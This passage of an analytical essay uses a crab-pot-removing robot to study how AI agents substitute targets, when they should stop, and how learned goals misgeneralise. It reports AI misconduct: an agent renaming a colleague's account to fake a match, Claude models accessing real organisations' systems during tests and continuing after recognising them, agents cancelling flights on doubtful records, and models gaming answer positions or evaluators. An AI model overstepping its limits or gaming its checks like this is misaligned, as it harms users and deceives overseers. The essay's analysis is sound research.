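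A list entry supplies the missing mark, so it rules out true fits as long as no two objects share an identifier. It doesn't rule out false fits, and it may even encourage looser matching. Unlike a robot with the description order, a robot sent for pot 7 fails if it can't find that pot, so it can then report success only by accepting something else as pot 7. The argument is right about true fits, but it doesn't show that lists produce fewer substitutes overall.

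### When any printer will do

Substitution is sometimes welcome, although the argument also relies on the assumption that it is bad. If someone sends a letter to the second-floor printer and that printer is broken, they will usually be glad if the computer uses the third-floor one, because any working printer will do. The same switch is a mistake if the document is a payslip and the third-floor printer is in a public corridor. The print command is identical in both cases, so the computer can't determine from the command alone whether a substitute is welcome.

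A message saying where the letter went would make most such mistakes harmless. Zhao and colleagues accept this as one proper way to act under doubt, provided the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. When they made the action reversible in a test of 13 agents, those that had previously held back acted more often. But of the 12 agents that acted when a second record matched, 11 told the user about the doubt in no more than half of those runs.

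### Two missiles that hit merchant ships

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine navy pilots launched a pair of Exocets at the British fleet, hoping to sink an aircraft carrier. An Exocet is an anti-ship missile that flies towards a position it receives at launch and then turns on its own radar, the seeker, to find a ship. *Atlantic Conveyor*, a reconstruction based on research by Gordon Brooks, describes what probably happened next. (The official inquiry's papers are at Kew and not online, according to The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falklands Conflict*.)

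The pilots' radar showed one small ship with two large ones behind it. They targeted the largest, most probably the carrier Hermes. The other large ship was Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant vessel full of helicopters and stores. The British saw the missiles coming, and Hermes turned bow-on to them to make her radar echo smaller. She and a frigate also fired chaff, which produces false echoes and may have distracted the missiles at first. Conveyor should have turned her stern to the missiles, but her orders from Hermes were to steer 040 degrees. The missiles were coming from 310 degrees, so that course would have put her side-on to them. When the missiles searched again, Conveyor was the larger echo. Witnesses on Hermes saw the missiles head for Hermes's bows and then veer away. They hit Conveyor, and twelve of her crew died.

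On this account, the seeker's criterion was a carrier-sized echo in the area it searched, with preference given to the larger echo. Conveyor met that criterion, although she was not the target the pilots intended. Hermes stopped returning the largest echo when the two ships turned, though neither had changed in size. A rule that prefers the largest echo will also pick a large ship whenever one is in view.

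The reconstruction suggests that an intended order to turn 40 degrees to port became an order to turn to port onto course 040. The smaller turn would have put Conveyor stern-on and probably saved her, but it would have left the missiles heading for Hermes and the thousands of people aboard. A different ship would have fit the targeting rule, but the rule would have been no better at telling a carrier from a merchant ship. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, was already exploiting that weakness by having two merchant ships pose as carriers elsewhere. He told Brooks that he would never have authorised turning Conveyor into danger.

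The second case happened in peacetime, in December 1988, when an American navy jet fired an unarmed Harpoon, another anti-ship missile, at an old hull during an exercise off the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The missile instead locked onto the Indian freighter Jagvivek and killed a crewman, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Missile Kills Merchant Ship’s Crewman*. According to a Navy statement in the Los Angeles Times (1988), the shot had passed close enough to the freighter's path for the missile to home in on it. The reports don't give the seeker's exact rule, but it evidently didn't exclude freighters.

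Nothing in these reports suggests that the hull had moved. A missile that attacks whatever ship its seeker detects can miss a target that is still in place, so premise 2 is stronger than necessary for a substitution to occur.

The Navy had tried to make premise 3 false by closing several thousand square miles of ocean with a notice to mariners. But the notice could not force ships to stay out, and the freighter was in the range. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), the freighter's captain said that he was following a course the Navy had given him, and that he had heard 40 minutes before the hit that he was out of the danger area. The Navy could not confirm this. Whether or not he was right, a search of the range for other ships just before launch would probably have prevented the death. Human crews also substitute one target for another, as an American aircrew did at Kunduz in 2015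 when it attacked a hospital instead of the intended building.

### Robots told to fetch something that isn't there

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight of these models in simulation. In one group of tasks, it changed the instruction to name an object or destination that was not in the scene. The robots still completed the original task in 64.3 per cent of runs on average, compared with about 90 per cent when the instruction matched the scene. With the changed instructions, the rate ranged from 32 to 79 per cent across models.

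A robot told to move an absent object usually moved the familiar object to the familiar place. The robot may hardly be using the words at all, rather than searching for the nearest match. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, and the arm still made the motion of grasping it where it usually stood. When they put the bottle back and replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot made almost the same movements as before. A better description would not help a robot that barely uses its instructions.

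Hou and colleagues also told the models to check the instruction first and hold back if something was wrong. One model, π0-FAST, then had a completion rate 20.8 percentage points lower on faulty tasks across all kinds of conflict, but also 38.8 points lower on sound ones. The warning seems to have disrupted the model's performance generally.

Models that write a plan before the robot moves do somewhat better. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them with pictures and requests such as "Give me the rubber duck" when there was no duck. The models declined or asked for clarification in 41.3 per cent of such cases, but in only 2.6 per cent of cases where several objects fit the request. When GPT 5.4 wrongly went ahead, it sometimes invented an object or treated a doubtful one as confirmed. *HEAL* (2025) also found that planners named objects that were not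 in a simulated home, most often when the task contradicted the scene.

In tests by Yeke and colleagues, a written policy on when to hold back raised the share of faulty requests that one robot planner declined from 18.2 to 90.8 per cent, across all the kinds tested. However, the benchmark contained only requests that the model should decline, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. The result for π0-FAST is a reason to test valid requests as well.

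Yeke and colleagues also counted it as a failure when GPT 5.4 planned to look around for the object and then pick it up. This seems harsh, since a duck that is missing from one photograph may be in the next room. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a robot has to explore to establish that the target is absent. A robot that cannot report a missing target may settle on a similar object or search indefinitely, but simply adding a "not found" option can make it give up too early. How long it should look is part of the wider question of when a task should end.

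### A renamed colleague

Software agents can change the records they search, which gives them another way to produce a match. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) tested agents in a simulated company. In one task, an agent had to ask a particular colleague questions on the company's chat system. When it could not find that person, it changed another user's name to the colleague's.

This is similar to loosening, but the agent kept the criterion, a user with that name, and changed a user to meet it. The crab-pot robot would be doing the same if it could not find pot 7 and painted a 7 on the nearest pot. The order specified one particular person, so listing the target does not prevent this kind of substitution if the agent can edit the identifiers. If the order had used an account number that the agent could not change, renaming another user would not have worked, though the agent could still have decided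 to message somebody else. *TheAgentCompany* reports the case as an example and gives no rate for it.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often agents act on a record that may be the wrong one. They gave irreversible jobs, such as the flight cancellation, to 36 agents built on earlier models and to three of the newest models, and varied what the search revealed.

| What the search returns | Earlier agents that act | Newest models that act |
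|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with the total number of matches | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) are far more careful than the earlier ones, but only when the results contain a hint of another record. The second row, which has no such hint, is the closest to a missing target, because a deleted record usually leaves none. A system could add one, for example by returning "one match, and one booking in this name deleted yesterday".

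The same researchers added a second customer to a simulated shop, with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the namesake first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also required the right street, the agents completed tasks at nearly the normal rate. This check should also help when the account is missing, because the lookup would return nothing instead of a stranger's account.

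Two other tests mix missing items with different problems. *Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents went ahead with high-risk actions in 70 per cent of cases instead of asking. That figure also covers vague and incomplete requests, so the rate for missing items alone could be higher or lower. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical tasks, one to carry out and one to decline. The best model got both right in 59.5 per cent of pairs, while random choices would get at most 25 per cent. Some models acted before noticing the problem. Asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled the flight and then discovered that there was no suitable seat. They would have avoided this by checking for the seat before cancelling.

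Agents seldom ask users questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0 per cent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8 per cent) asked a question in more than 5 per cent of the information tasks. Asking also works only if the user knows what exists. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent succeeded when it worked from the original request without asking a question. An agent that had first looked up the available years could have offered 2024.

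### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had accessed three organisations' real systems during tests. The targets were supposed to belong to fictional companies. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines had been connected to the internet by mistake. The instructions set no limit on where the model could look for the information it had to find.

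Telling a model that it has no internet access works like the assumption Reiter called domain closure. If the test contains everything there is, anything the model can reach must belong to the test. That premise was false, and the instructions included no other way for the model to tell a fictional company from a real one.

Two of the three incidents were substitutions. In one, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target and took the real namesake for it, which was a true fit as far as the name went. In the other, the model could not reach its target and moved on to an unrelated company, which looks more like a loosened criterion. (In the third incident, the model had not aimed at the organisation it affected.)

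Anthropic thinks that a clear statement of which systems were in and out of scope would probably have prevented the incidents. This is plausible, but the statement would need to identify the target by something no outside system could share, because the company's name alone would also have fit the namesake. The model also has to respect the limit. In all four runs that reached the namesake, it eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In the incident with the unrelated company, a newer model stopped when it recognised that the system was real, but it had already got in.

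## When the task is finished

A robot working from a list of twelve pots crosses off each one it lifts, so it has nothing left to do after at most twelve lifts. An order to remove any abandoned pot sets no such limit. The robot may lift twelve pots and then find a thirteenth that broke loose that morning, and the order doesn't specify whether it should stop once the bay is clear or keep patrolling all winter.

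Researchers who design software agents call the first kind of task an achievement goal and the second a maintenance goal. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives the examples of a self-driving car's destination, which the car discards as a goal on arrival, and a thermostat's temperature range, which the thermostat has to preserve for as long as it runs. If $A_t$ is the set of abandoned pots in the bay at time $t$, and $s$ is the date by which the office wants the bay clear, the two goals are

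$$\exists t\,(A_t = \varnothing) \quad \text{(achievement)}$$

$$\forall t\,(t \geq s \rightarrow A_t = \varnothing) \quad \text{(maintenance)}$$

Maintenance goals and achievement goals can each specify their targets by list or by description. "Keep these twelve pots out of the bay" is a maintenance goal with a list, and if the owner of pot 9 sets it again every spring, the robot has to remove it each time. "Clear the bay once" is an achievement goal with a description. A list does guarantee that no new object can add to the work.

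Maintenance goals also differ in when the agent acts. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) distinguishes reactive goals, which an agent restores after they are violated, from proactive goals, which it tries to keep from being violated. A robot with a reactive goal refuels when its tank falls below a set level. In the bay, a reactive robot would lift each abandoned pot after it appeared, while a proactive one might warn fishers about frayed lines. It might also haul up all forty working pots so that nobody could abandon them there.

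### When an agent may give up

The best-known rule for ending an achievement goal comes from Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). An agent with a persistent goal keeps it until the agent believes either that it has achieved the goal or that it never can. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, give the definition in symbols, for an agent $x$ and a condition $\varphi$ that it wants to bring about:

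$$\begin{aligned}\text{P-GOAL}(x,\varphi) \equiv\ & \text{CHOOSE}(x, \text{LATER}\,\varphi) \land \text{BEL}(x, \lnot\varphi)\ \land \\ & \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,\varphi) \lor \text{BEL}(x, \Box\lnot\varphi),\ \lnot\text{CHOOSE}(x, \text{LATER}\,\varphi)\big)\end{aligned}$$

The first line means that the agent aims for $\varphi$ to hold later and believes that it doesn't hold now. The second means that before the agent stops aiming for $\varphi$, it must come to believe that $\varphi$ holds or that it never will ($\Box$ stands for "always").

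If the office's list order sets a single goal of having all twelve pots ashore, losing pot 3 makes that goal impossible, and the rule lets the robot go home with nine abandoned pots still on the bottom. If the order sets a separate goal for each pot, the robot can give up on pot 3 and still lift the others.

The robot can give up on pot 3 only if it believes the pot will never be ashore, and failing to find it isn't enough to justify that belief. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that pot 3 is as likely to be in the bay as out at sea, and that a full sweep would find it four times out of five if it were in the bay. The chance that it is in the bay falls to 17 per cent after one empty sweep, 4 per cent after two and 0.8 per cent after three. That chance never reaches zero, and the tide might bring the pot back, so the designer has to decide what counts as believing that the pot is gone.

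Many agent designs therefore add other conditions for dropping a goal. In *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014), an agent drops a goal when it has achieved it or when the goal's time runs out. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) suggests that an agent should retry a goal only if it has the resources, and should drop any goal that lacks the designer's specification or the user's approval. The second rule would help with stale entries, since the office could withdraw its approval for pot 9 when the owner returned.

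Cohen and Levesque's rule is one of several possible degrees of persistence. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention), distinguished three:

| Commitment | The agent keeps an intention until | Pot 3, out at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | Keeps searching |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded or no longer can | Gives up when it believes the pot is out of reach |
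| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal | Gives up in that case too, and also if it drops the goal for another reason |

Rao and Georgeff also assumed that no agent keeps an intention for ever. They proved that, under this assumption, a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded, but its success is guaranteed only if its beliefs are true. With pot 3 out at sea, a blindly committed robot could give up its intention only by coming to believe something false, for instance that some other pot is pot 3.

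The description order gives different results when nothing fits. If the order is to clear the bay and the robot finds no abandoned pots, it believes the goal is achieved and drops it. If it believed the bay was clear before it started, it never had a persistent goal, because the definition requires it to believe that $\varphi$ is false. If the order is "Bring me an abandoned pot", the robot hasn't achieved the goal, but the rule makes it wait because a fisher may abandon a pot next week, so it has no reason to think it never will achieve it.

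An order to keep the bay clear still stands when the bay is empty, so the software needs a way for someone else to end the task. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* defines how to suspend or abort goals of monitoring as well as goals of accomplishment. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* describes the programming language GOAL, in which agents are blindly committed by default, but a programmer can include a "drop" action that removes a goal whether or not the agent has achieved it.

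### Twelve pots and two more a day

Even an order to clear the bay once may take far longer than the number of pots suggests. A simple queue model shows why. It assumes that

- the bay starts with 12 abandoned pots,
- fishers abandon new ones at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a day,
- the robot lifts one pot at a time, in random times that average out at $\mu$ pots a day when there are pots to lift,
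- it finds the last pot as quickly as the first, and
- it recognises every pot correctly and stops the first time the bay is clear.

At three pots a day and no new ones, the job takes 4 days on average. To include new pots, let $m$ be the average time the robot needs to bring the number of pots down by one. Lifting one pot takes $1/\mu$ days. During that time $\lambda/\mu$ new pots arrive on average, and each of them takes another $m$ days to work off. So

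$$m = \frac{1}{\mu} + \frac{\lambda}{\mu}\,m, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad m = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

With two new pots a day, $m$ is one day and the whole job takes $12/(3-2) = 12$ days on average. In that time the robot lifts 36 pots, 24 of which were abandoned after it started. If the lifting times follow an exponential distribution, as standard queue models assume, the standard deviation of the job's length is nearly eight days.

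With three new pots a day, the robot will eventually clear the bay, but the equation gives no finite mean time. With four a day, its chance of ever clearing the bay is only $(3/4)^{12}$, or about 3 per cent. If the last few pots take longer to find than the first, as they probably would, the results are worse. Under the list order, the new pots make no difference.

The robot stops when it classifies nothing in the bay as an abandoned pot, so a working pot mistaken for an abandoned one adds to the queue just as a new abandoned pot would. If this happens $f$ times a day, the mean time is $12/(\mu - \lambda - f)$. The table assumes that a mistaken lift takes as long as a correct one, and that fishers replace the pots they lose.

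| New abandoned pots a day | False recognitions a day | Mean days until the robot stops | Working pots lifted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 24 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | Unbounded | Unbounded |

In the third row nobody abandons another pot, but the robot works three times as long as it should and takes two working pots for every abandoned one. If the robot misses abandoned pots, it may register the bay as clear and stop too early.

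### Counting the pots again

So far the list order seems to end by itself, apart from the search for missing pots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom challenged this idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary, his example is an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it still does better by becoming more certain that there really are ten than by doing nothing. For the crab-pot robot, the argument runs:

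1. The robot's only goal is that all twelve listed pots are ashore.
2. It always does whatever makes this most probable.
3. It can never be certain, because its tag reader or its memory may be wrong.
4. Another check, with a chance to correct any mistake, always makes success a little more probable, and stopping does not.
5. So the robot never stops.

Bostrom worried more about resources than about wasted time. Better checking takes more equipment, so a very capable agent would keep acquiring it, which would harm people.

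A list limits the targets but not the amount of work. This is not a reason to prefer descriptions, since a robot told to clear the bay would have to make sure that no abandoned pot lies anywhere in it, which is harder than recounting twelve pots on a quay.

Premise 2 does not hold for an ordinary checklist program, which stops when it has crossed off the last number, however doubtful the tag was, because nobody programmed it to maximise a probability. Premise 4 also leaves out the resources that checking uses. Suppose the robot starts with a 1 per cent doubt and a recount would catch nine mistakes in ten. The first recount then raises the chance of success by up to 0.9 percentage points and the second by only about 0.09. If each recount uses resources worth a thousandth of the finished job, the robot should do one and stop. But this reason for stopping applies only if the robot's goal takes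 those resources into account, and in Bostrom's example the agent's goal covers only the paperclips.

One response is to give an agent of that kind a probability threshold for stopping, such as 99.5 per cent. The robot then does not need to be certain, but a goal of being at least 99.5 per cent sure only permits it to stop, so the designer has to add that the task ends when the robot reaches the threshold. The robot also needs a second threshold for giving up, because with pot 3 out at sea it will never be 99.5 per cent sure that all twelve pots are ashore.

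Another reply is to limit the agent's effort. Commenters on *Superintelligence 12* proposed caps on energy, on computing cycles and on the area the agent may touch. One added that the energy cap would "somehow" have to cover everything under the agent's control. Such a cap is easy to apply to a robot with one battery but difficult to apply to an agent that can hire people or start other programs. Another commenter noted that Bostrom had considered similar limits at length and still thought such an agent would be extremely hard to constrain.

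The third reply is an action that ends the task regardless of the evidence. Hartmann and Koller (2024), in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*, found that most test environments for software agents require a special final action, such as "stop", while some detect completion themselves. They consider the second kind easier because the agent doesn't have to recognise that it has finished. The difference is more serious for Bostrom's agent, which would never choose to stop.

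The office could instead make the robot's winch lock after the twelfth lift. But a robot that fits premise 2 and knows about the lock has a reason to put off the twelfth lift while it rechecks the first eleven. A time limit avoids this because the robot can't delay it. Writing the deadline into the goal is better still, as in "have the twelve pots ashore at noon on Friday". After noon, nothing the robot does can change whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to keep checking. However, any mistake it hasn't found by then will remain.

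### Limits on count, time and area

An office can add limits to either order. Some proposals for regulating autonomous weapons use the same kinds of limit.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Count: no more than 12 lifts | New pots and false recognitions adding to the lifting without end | Endless searching or checking; twelve wrong lifts |
| Time: stop at noon on Friday | Endless searching, checking and lifting | Wrong lifts before the deadline; unfinished work |
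| Area: stay inside the bay | Following a pot out to sea or taking pots from the next bay | New pots drifting in, so the task may never end |

Only the time limit ensures that the robot stops. It also limits the number of lifts, but loosely, because a robot that lifts three pots a day could remove about fifteen in five days, and a faster one could remove many more. A description therefore needs both a deadline and a limit on count. A list already limits the count, so it mainly needs a deadline for pots like number 3.

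A count limit should be worded as a cap ("no more than twelve"), not a quota ("bring in twelve"). The bay held only eleven abandoned pots on Tuesday, so a robot with a quota would have had to wait for another or take a working pot. The cap should count every lift, including those the robot later recognises as mistakes, because otherwise it wouldn't limit those mistakes.

### Paid by the pot

Payment can undo a stopping condition. Suppose the office pays a contractor $10 for each abandoned pot. If nobody abandons any more, the contractor earns $120 and is out of work in about four days. If two new pots arrive every day, it earns $20 a day for as long as the scheme lasts. In the long run its daily income is

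$$10 \times \min(\lambda, \mu),$$

so with a robot that can lift three pots a day, income rises with the number of new pots until it reaches $30 at three a day. That is exactly the rate at which the mean time to clear the bay becomes unbounded.

The contractor can profit from this without cutting any lines, by not reporting the frayed ones its robot passes. A robot trained with a reward of one point per removal has the same incentive, and it might also learn to drop a pot back into the water and lift it again for another point. If nobody inspects the pots, removing a working one earns as much as removing an abandoned one.

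Paying once for each number on a list removes the reward for new pots and caps the bill at $120. But it gives nobody a reason to lift pot 13, and a contractor could earn $10 by passing off another pot as the missing pot 3. The office could instead pay for each day an inspector finds no abandoned pots. That would reward the contractor for reporting frayed lines, but also for hauling up working pots before anyone can abandon them, unless the office deducted more for each working pot hauled up than it paid for a clear day.

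## What a learned goal refers to

So far the harbour office has given the robot its orders in words. It could instead train the robot by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a reward signal strengthens the ones that score well. Suppose the robot practises in a replica of the bay and gets a point each time it lifts one of the twelve pots the diver surveyed. After training, it lifts those twelve and nothing else. It may have learned a list of twelve targets, or a description that the twelve happen to satisfy.

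The points can't settle which. A reward depends only on what the robot does in the situations it meets, so any goals that call for the same behaviour in all those situations earn the same score. "Lift pots 1 to 12" is one such goal, but "lift weedy pots" and "lift anything north of the pier" may be others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals, $U$ and $\tilde U$, if they have the same set of best policies in every training situation $\sigma$ (a policy is a rule for choosing actions):

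$$\Pi^*_U(\sigma) = \Pi^*_{\tilde U}(\sigma) \quad \text{for all } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

If the two goals differ enough elsewhere, training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations.

The reward alone seems unlikely to teach a list, because the robot would respond in the same way to anything that gave the same readings as pot 7. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of other objects. The agents tended to go for objects that shared features with the training goal, and shape usually counted for more than colour. Their choices were orderly enough that scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, which object an agent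 would reach more often. Agents that went on to train with a second object were still drawn to features of the first. However, each maze contained a new cross, so this training rewarded reaching a kind of object and could not have taught anything narrower.

A trained system can still act on a listed target if it receives the list with the order. The office could train the robot to fetch whichever pot an operator marks at the start, with look-alikes nearby and a different pot each time. The robot would then learn a general rule, "fetch the marked one", and the operator's mark would identify the particular pot. Agents built on language models work roughly this way, since they take their tasks from written instructions.

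### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case of a learned goal going wrong comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

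Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and measured how often the agent got the coin. Their agent trained on 100,000 levels and then played 50,000 new ones with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the new levels, slightly more than the 55.50 per cent for a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right. The program often got the coin because it was on the way. In one level, the trained agent repeatedly jumped against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

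Both "go right" and "go to the wall" fit the training levels. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. All 114 times that the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the agent's network that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. So the same training had produced actions that fit "go right" and estimates that fit "go to the wall", and neither description involves the coin.

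The table shows this and two similar experiments by Langosco and colleagues.

| In training | Goals that fit | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the right-hand end | Get the coin; go right | Coin anywhere | Went right |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | Reach the line; reach the yellow thing | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
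| Reward for opening chests, with keys scarce | Open chests; collect keys | Keys plentiful | Usually collected every key before opening the last chest |

The yellow gem result is the opposite of Brown and Young's, where agents usually followed shape over colour. Both groups used mazes and agents that worked from images, so a designer can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will learn to follow.

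More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues reduced it greatly by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere.

But a few separating cases may not be enough, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute goal call for different behaviour. A policy that always follows the substitute loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$,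 it can accept this one. In use, if the goals differ in a share $\beta$ of situations and the policy can lose more than $C$ in each of those, its average loss can exceed $\beta C$. Suppose one training pot in 200 is weedy but in use, and training tolerates an average loss of 0.01. A robot that lifts every weedy pot loses at most 0.005 on average, so it passes. In a bay where half the pots are weedy but in use and the robot loses more than 0.8 on each mistake, its average loss is more than 0.4.

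In their experiments with simple grid mazes, ordinary training went wrong until the share of levels that separated the goals reached about 10 per cent in two of the environments and about 1 per cent in the third. They then tried an adversary that picks the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This raised the share of separating levels in most cases, and the most advanced version worked even when only one level in 100,000 initially separated the goals. That version relied on an exact solution to every maze, which nobody would have for a real bay. The method also needs a correct reward in the cases that separate the goals, so somebody would have to find out which of the weedy pots were abandoned.

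Another approach is to ask a person to choose between goals that training did not distinguish. Armstrong and colleagues' method produced two candidate goals from unlabelled images of the new levels and had a person choose one, after which the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. This result comes from a company's test of its proprietary method on one game.

### Language models and option A

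Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, adapted the coin experiment to language models. They trained ten small and medium-sized models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the right answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent, and its share of A answers rose from 26 to 94 per cent. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so this outcome isn't inevitable, though size alone did not predict it.

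Some of the affected models could still do the maths. According to a second model acting as judge, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned to the right solution and then picked a wrong option in 66 per cent of cases. A mechanical check of the numbers gave only 19 per cent, so the true rate is uncertain, but both figures were far lower for models trained on shuffled options. The bias also spread to other subjects. On one question with a harmful option and an honest one, the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option 84 per cent of the time when it was A and never when it was B.

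The evidence is more mixed for agents that act over many steps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) put a useless key in a grid with no door. The agent picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. When the key lay on one of two equally good routes, the agent picked it up in 67.3 per cent of runs, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if it were indifferent to the key. This resembles the behaviour of the key-collecting agent above, but the tendency is much weaker.

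Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested agents in a simulated stock-trading job. Recent models largely kept to their goal, even under adversarial pressure. But many drifted when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. One possible explanation is that "follow the instruction" and "carry on as the record has gone so far" nearly always coincide in training, as the coin and the right-hand end did, but the experiment did not test this. A drifted agent may also combine goals instead of swapping one for another. In an earlier study of goal drift, *Technical Report* (2025), agents whose goal had changed partway through a run and who then stated a drifted goal nearly always described a mixture of the two.

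### What "abandoned" points to

Even a robot that learned the right goal for every training pot would need something in its own model of the bay to represent "abandoned". In the office's model, whether an owner has given up a pot is a latent variable, one that people infer from signs such as weed and rust. The robot's model contains only the signs. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks which variables in another model or in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

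The difficulty is that people value the actual state of things, although they can act only on their estimate of it. Let $Z$ be the true state of the pots, $u(Z)$ how good that state is, and $o$ what the office observes. The office can judge only

$$\mathbb{E}[u(Z) \mid o],$$

the value it expects given what it has seen. If the office rewards the robot for results that look good, the robot can raise this figure by improving $Z$ or by influencing $o$, for example by photographing each pot from the side that hides the fresh bait. Wentworth's example is grimmer. An AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns that they dislike mass graves in the news, so it favours worlds where the killing goes unreported. A milder version has already happened: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators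 that they were right, without making them right more often.

Better observation would not always help, because the variable may correspond to nothing. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose that, unknown to the office, the fishers run a cooperative in which they share all the pots and each member hauls whichever is nearest. No pot has an individual owner, so the question of whether its owner has given it up has no answer. A robot that adopts the office's model will be bad at predicting which pots somebody will come back for, but a robot with a better model will have no variable for what the office asked for.

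The robot can make the same discovery itself. Suppose its designers gave it the office's model and wrote its goal in terms of owners, and after a season of watching boats it replaces that model with one in which pots circulate among members. The goal still exists, but its terms no longer refer to anything. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists.

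De Blanc proposed translating the goal. For each state $s$ of the new model, a map $\phi$ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state $r$ of the old one, and the new goal is the old one averaged over those probabilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_r \phi(r \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(r)$$

A search program chooses the map between the two models that makes each model's translated predictions match the other's as closely as possible. De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a four-cell corridor, and which then learns that the corridor has five cells. The map matched the two right ends and split the new corridor's middle cell about equally between the old corridor's two inner cells. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end. He described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

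The pots are more like the middle cell. Suppose the map treats a pot resting between two members as half abandoned and half in use. If the office set 1 point for lifting an abandoned pot and a penalty of 3 for lifting one in use, a resting pot scores −1, and the robot leaves it. With a penalty of 0.5, it scores 0.25, and the robot lifts it. The office chose neither penalty with shared pots in mind. The map can't correct for that, because it matches the models' predictions and doesn't reflect why anyone wanted the pots gone, so the robot should ask whether to lift a resting pot.

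The list order still works in this crisis, because "pots 1 to 12" doesn't mention owners. It would fail if the robot's new model divided the bay into different objects. If the members turn out to swap frames, mesh and tags whenever they make repairs, there may be no fact about which pot is number 7.

### Present values or later ones

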